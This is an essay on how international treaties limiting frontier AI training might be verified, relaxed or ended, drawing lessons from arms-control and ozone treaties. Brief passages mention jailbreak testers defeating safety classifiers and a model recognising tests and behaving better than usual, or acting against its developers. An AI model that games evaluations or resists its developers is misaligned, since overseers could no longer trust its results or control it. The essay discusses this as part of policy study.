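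The 1972 agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) left the Soviet Union with more land-based missile launchers than the United States, which was ahead in warheads. This fits poorly with the post's suggestion that the Soviet Union accepted a freeze while slightly behind, as Chinese developers might now. The agreement capped launchers but not the warheads on each missile, and both countries went on to fit more warheads per missile. AI companies could respond similarly to a limit on releases by making each release a bigger jump in capability.

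### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Frontier AI shares features with all three technologies, but the combination is worse than any of them:

| | Nuclear missiles | Biological weapons | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the technology | Governments | Governments, with much of the know-how in civilian laboratories | Chemical companies | Mostly private companies |
| What outsiders can count | Missiles and launchers | Very little | Production, trade and gas in the air | Large groups of chips, but not copies of a model |
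| Civilian use | Little, apart from space launch | Medicine and vaccines | Almost all use | Almost all use |
| How fast the technology changes | Over decades | Over years | Over years | Over months |
| What a cheat could gain | A limited military advantage | A weapon of uncertain value | Modest illegal profits | A dominant market position, perhaps a decisive military one |

Reagan and Gorbachev gave up weapons that their own governments owned. An American president would first need the power to restrain OpenAI or Google, and China's leaders would have to restrain companies such as Alibaba. The Montreal Protocol shows that states can restrain private industry through a treaty. But the companies it regulated could switch to substitutes, while AI companies have borrowed and spent money expecting better models.

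An AI violation is harder to undo because models can be copied. Inspectors could confirm that an SS-20 missile was gone by watching a crew destroy it, and the United States could at least demand that Russia destroy its 9M729 missiles. If a company or government trained a forbidden model, nobody could confirm that it had deleted every copy, so an agreement has to prevent the training run. In this respect AI is closer to biological weapons, because a small sample can regrow a stockpile.

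AI is also closer to biology than to missiles because its uses are mostly civilian. Under the INF Treaty, any banned missile found after 1991 was a violation, whatever its owner intended. But a data centre training a forbidden general model could claim to be training a medical one, just as a laboratory could claim to be doing peaceful research under the Biological Weapons Convention. Inspectors at Votkinsk could tell a permitted missile from a banned one by measuring it. The nearest equivalent for AI is counting the operations in a training run, but that count becomes less useful as methods improve.

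Speed may be the most serious difference between AI and the subjects of past treaties. New START gave its parties seven years to reach the limits. If the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, it falls about 2,200-fold in seven years. Even in the four years between the Montreal Protocol's scientific reviews, it would fall 81-fold. The United States could spend 11 years disputing Russia's 9M729 missile because its nuclear deterrent still worked, but no government could safely argue that long about a secret AI project when breakout time might be months.

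Trade rules from past treaties may carry over best to AI, because AI depends on a few suppliers of advanced chips. Members could reserve chips and cloud services for countries that accept the limits, which would give most governments a reason to join. China would have less reason to join, because the United States already restricts its access to advanced chips and China is building its own supply.

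Rendall and colleagues doubt that restrictions can hold indefinitely. They expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and they think proposals for an international AI agency or monopoly face some of the obstacles that have long faced plans for international control of atomic energy. They see more promise in steering AI towards defensive uses and in joint safety research, which could succeed even if other agreements fail. Joint research would make whoever built superintelligence first more likely to know how to align it. It would also be easier to start than a treaty, because participants would not have to trust their rivals to slow down.

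## How an agreement to limit AI could end safely

New START expired on a date both governments had known for years, and they had not agreed on a replacement. An AI agreement that ended the same way could be far more dangerous. If every limit on training lapses on the same day, each party will expect a race to begin the next day and will want to prepare. It can buy chips, build data centres and plan its largest training run without breaking the limits on training. Its rivals will notice and do the same, or start training before the limits lapse. This is a practical version of the unravelling argument that a known last period removes the reason to cooperate in earlier ones.

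The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size and guns of warships. Any party could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice, but not before the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in 1934, and its navy was designing the Yamato, the largest battleship ever built, while the limits were still in force.

The parties therefore have to coordinate their exit as closely as their entry. They need to agree in advance on what would justify looser limits, how fast the limits would then rise, and what each side may prepare in the meantime. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined earlier treaties on weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that specified when its purpose would count as achieved. Their exit clauses mostly cover a country that wants to leave before that point.

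### What would justify looser limits

Finke assumes an agreement much like Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, with a cap on the compute used to train a model. He also assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed it and that no party can switch off another's chips. A relaxation condition must be met before the parties raise the cap. Finke calls it a termination condition if meeting it ends the agreement altogether. He expects the parties to raise the cap gradually, in several steps.

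The right condition for ending an agreement depends on why the parties signed it. They might want to prevent a loss of human control over AI, engineered pandemics, a breakdown of military deterrence or mass unemployment. Suppose one government signed because it feared losing control of AI and another because it feared unemployment. A breakthrough in alignment would remove the first government's reason for restraint but not the second's. Two governments can agree on a cap without discussing their reasons, and not discover that those reasons differ until one of them wants to raise the cap.

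Finke judges conditions by four standards. Accuracy means that the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to meet it on paper only. Verifiability means that everyone can tell whether it has been met. A condition preserves sovereignty if it leaves each country a plausible way out, and has precedent if earlier treaties used it successfully. His ratings are as follows:

| Condition | What loosens the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
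|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only the consent of all parties, with rare exceptions | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | A date, unless the parties vote to extend | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | One party withdraws and explains what has changed | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | A period without serious harm from AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
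| Global AI project | The creation of a joint project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | Evidence that safety research and society are ready | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Later specification | Conditions that the parties write during the agreement | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. That order favours progress in preparedness, the only condition he rates high on accuracy.

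Some of the other ratings look generous. An absence of incidents gets "high" for verifiability, although Finke notes that it may be unclear whether to blame an AI system, its user, its owner or its maker. A party that wanted the limits to stay could also stage incidents. One database he cites counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so a few staged ones might not stand out. Even a record free of staged incidents would be of little use for predicting what happens after the cap rises, because it would cover only the weaker models the agreement had allowed.

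### One condition, step by step

Suppose the parties cap training at 10^24 operations and agree to raise the cap to 10^25 when a council of experts finds that AI developers are ready.

The parties first need to give the council a question to answer. They could ask whether the agreement still substantially reduces the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years. Finke warns that governments may reject the answer, because they may be more or less cautious than the experts or care more about other harms. He suggests that the parties instead choose narrower questions in advance, like the unsolved problems for which mathematicians offer prizes. For example, the council might require a mathematical proof that a model meets certain safety requirements, or an explanation of a model's outputs in concepts that people can understand.

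A test against misuse is an easier requirement to picture. Well-paid testers spend a fixed time trying to make a capable model give harmful answers, and the model passes if they never succeed. Finke describes a trial of this kind for Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters meant to block such answers. In 3,000 hours, no tester got harmful answers in all ten test cases, though testers often succeeded in single cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days.

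The result therefore depends heavily on how many testers there are and how long they work. A country eager to raise the cap would argue for a short test, while one that wanted to keep the cap could demand a test that no model would pass. Companies would train their models to pass whatever test the council chose. A model might also recognise the test and behave better than usual, a concern that Astra's safety tests had already raised. A model that resists misuse may still act against its developers on its own.

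The council would also need to see evidence that developers want to keep secret. In *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, considers this a serious obstacle to international approval. Within one country, competing companies can show their methods to a regulator that does not compete with them. But the United States and China would each assume that the other's experts on the council would pass on what they learned. Any hidden project could then use those methods, which would shorten the time that restraint could safely last. The parties could share everything openly, as Plan A proposes, but the leading country would lose much of its advantage. Carlsmith hopes that AI-assisted checking might allow approvals without full disclosure.

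Finally, suppose the council approves the increase in the cap and China objects. If every party must agree, the cap stays where it is and the United States may withdraw. If a majority can decide, China may conclude that the agreement no longer protects it. Finke would let the parties, not just the experts, accept the conditions, and suggests that consent from a chosen group of countries could be enough if unanimity seemed unlikely. Small increases would also help, because a government can accept losing a vote on one step more easily than losing a vote on the whole agreement.

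### A fixed date or evidence of safety

A fixed end date avoids most of these arguments. Everyone knows when it arrives, and no council can keep the limits in place forever. But the limits would end whether or not AI had become safer. Companies that expect no renewal can spend the final years preparing for a race, and Finke notes that the agreement might then need extra limits on preparation, which would be harder to enforce. Lobbyists would also know when to press governments to let the agreement lapse.

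Unlike a fixed delay, a condition based on evidence can respond to what researchers find. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models this with a decision-maker who does not know whether a newly built system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a 99% chance or one of five values in between. Safety work gradually lowers the risk, and another test follows each time the risk falls 20% from its level at the previous one. The system's chance of failing a test equals its risk at the time. Under the best policy, the decision-maker releases the system sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

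These tests can expose a terrible system, but they can hardly distinguish a 20% risk from a 10% risk. A system with a 20% risk passes a given test four times in five, and one with a 10% risk passes nine times in ten. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results, and rival governments under commercial pressure may not be.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing its limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of that term, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The proposal is modelled on the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed countries to research on the ozone layer two years before the Montreal Protocol set binding limits. AI changes too fast to postpone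 the limits, so Finke would impose them at once and postpone only the conditions for lifting them.

Under his plan, it matters a great deal what happens to the limits if the parties can't agree on anything. If the limits lapse, a country that wants to race only has to block every proposal for five years. If they stay in place, a country that benefits from them can keep them by blocking every proposal. The parties could reduce both temptations by agreeing at the start on a slow rise in the cap, which would go ahead unless they voted for a faster or slower one.

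Finke would also let a country withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice, because signatories might need to respond if a country outside the agreement bought enough chips to catch up. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. But a signatory that wanted to race could use the same clause, and the others would have only four months to react. Finke would leave the clause out if no outsider could realistically catch up.

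### A joint project as the way out

Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored AI project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions they propose. Countries would develop advanced AI together, while the old limits would still apply to everyone outside the project. Companies that say they would slow down if their rivals did would no longer have rivals at the frontier. The project could spend more on safety, pause without being overtaken and, in Finke's view, give more people a say in how AI develops.

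Finke doubts that governments would create it. They would have to cooperate, perhaps more closely than they ever have, and it could become more powerful than any one of them. If the agreement let the limits end only once a particular country took part, that country could keep the limits on everyone else by staying out. Plan A's restart in 2040 avoids a merger and relies on each side being able to see the other's research.

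Setting up the project also wouldn't settle when its next model was safe to build. The project would need its own conditions for relaxing limits, though its members could apply them without fearing that a competitor would get ahead.

Carlsmith worries more about the power such a project would have. An aviation regulator can approve aircraft without building any, but there is no obvious neutral body to do the same for AI between states. The countries that controlled the joint project might therefore both own the most capable AI and decide whether anyone else could develop it. Opening the project to more countries would spread that control, but would also make the project harder to set up and its secrets harder to keep.

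### Overhang and the timing of a slowdown

Lifting the limits can cause a sudden jump in capability, even if everyone agrees that the danger has passed. While the limits keep companies from training larger models, chips continue to improve and researchers continue to find more efficient methods. These unused improvements are called an overhang, and a company can use them all at once when the limits end.

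AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two possibilities. After a pause, progress might resume at its old rate, so that a six-month pause delays all later progress by six months. Or it might speed up until it catches up to where it would have been without the pause. AI Impacts expects an outcome somewhere between the two.

The difference matters most in the range of capability just below the dangerous level, which felipecalerof's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* calls the critical window. Models in this range are advanced enough that researchers can study the real problems and use the models to help solve them, so a month of work there is worth more than a month earlier.

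An invented example shows how a pause can waste the time it gains. Suppose we measure capability in months of normal progress from today, and the critical window runs from level 6 to level 18. Without a slowdown, the world spends 12 months in that window. Suppose also that if progress catches up after a pause, it does so at twice the normal speed.

| Policy | Months in the window if progress resumes at the old rate | Months in the window if progress catches up |
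|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 12 | 12 |
| Six-month pause starting today | 12 | 9 |
| Six-month pause starting at level 12 | 18 | 15 |
| Half speed throughout the window | 24 | 24 |

A pause today adds no time to the window, and if progress later catches up, it shortens the window by three months because part of the catch-up happens inside it. A pause halfway through the window adds three to six months. Moving at half speed doubles the time available and lets researchers study steadily more capable models.

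felipecalerof therefore prefers caps that rise slowly to a complete stop. A constant cap on training compute already has some of this effect, since better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. He would add an AI R&D compute cap, and raise it for any company that made an approved case that it could manage faster progress safely.

Rising caps still create an overhang. In the example, two years at half speed leave capability 12 months behind where it could have been. Lifting the cap all at once would double the speed of progress for a year, when models would be the most dangerous yet. If the cap rose at one and a half times the normal speed, capability would catch up over two years, and the parties would need to keep their inspectors until then.

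A large overhang also makes the agreement harder to enforce while it lasts, because a cheater can make a bigger jump and more countries and companies can afford to reach the limit. But the overhang may grow more slowly during a long slowdown. If companies need fewer chips, manufacturers will earn less and improve chips more slowly. felipecalerof is unsure how strong this effect would be, particularly while demand for chips exceeds supply.

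Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest in the weeks and months after researchers first have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can then test their ideas on the system itself. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

This strategy assumes that people will recognise a safe stopping point and be able to stop there. Scher and colleagues answer that waiting until the last moment to pause may mean pausing too late, because dangerous abilities are hard to predict. Chips also spread while governments wait. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to monitor its use as well as training, even on small groups of chips.

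felipecalerof accepts that a full pause could be right if danger arrives suddenly, if there are no good warning signs, or if preparation takes so long that even slow progress would be too fast. The choice between an early stop and a rising cap therefore depends on how much warning people expect to get. An early agreement with a generous, slowly rising cap would at least have inspectors in place before anyone knew exactly where the critical window began.

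### Ending too soon, or never

Scher and colleagues worry most that restraint will end too soon. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but could still be too short, and they want evidence, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems, before restraint ends. They think an agreement should allow for decades of restraint, because leaders can always shorten it later. Restoring limits would be harder than lifting them, since the models trained in between would still exist.

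Waiting has costs too. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average and could have 1,400 with its help. If x is the chance that building it kills everyone, building it at once raises their life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. That compares acting now with never acting. When Bostrom lets people wait for safety to improve, the best delay is usually several years at most, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

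His calculation leaves out future generations, who would lose everything in a catastrophe and little from a delay. Carlsmith gives them a lot of weight. He puts the yearly risk of death for a person alive today at about 0.75%, and that of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would remove these dangers, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from AI by more than the danger people face in that year.

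Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. A government that judges the wait by deaths among people now alive would want to end the agreement after about nine years, when the risk is 7.5%. One that judges it by humanity's survival would want to wait about 28 years, until the risk is 1%. The two governments could therefore agree on all the evidence and still disagree by about two decades on when to end the agreement.

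Neither calculation supports waiting for certainty. Carlsmith objects to demands for a formal proof or near-total consensus, because other dangers continue while people wait. He also expects hidden projects to make a very long halt hard to sustain, and thinks deciding never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake. Others want limits on certain levels of capability to have no condition for relaxing them. Under general treaty law, a country usually cannot withdraw from an agreement that has no provision for ending it, but a government that felt trapped might break the agreement.

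Limits on AI can also last after they are no longer needed because someone benefits from them. Finke warns that an interested party might spend heavily to keep the limits even after safe development became possible. This party could be a country that would fall behind once the limits ended, or an agency that would lose its budget and its access to other countries' data centres. A longer agreement would also give a government more time to misuse the agreement's monitoring against critics.

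Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring openness, and adding sunset clauses, under which powers expire unless governments renew them. Under such clauses, powers to inspect can expire before the limits do, as they did under the INF Treaty. It would be safer for inspections and limits to expire together, and to hold the renewal vote several years before the deadline, so that the parties would have time to agree on a gradual exit if the vote failed.
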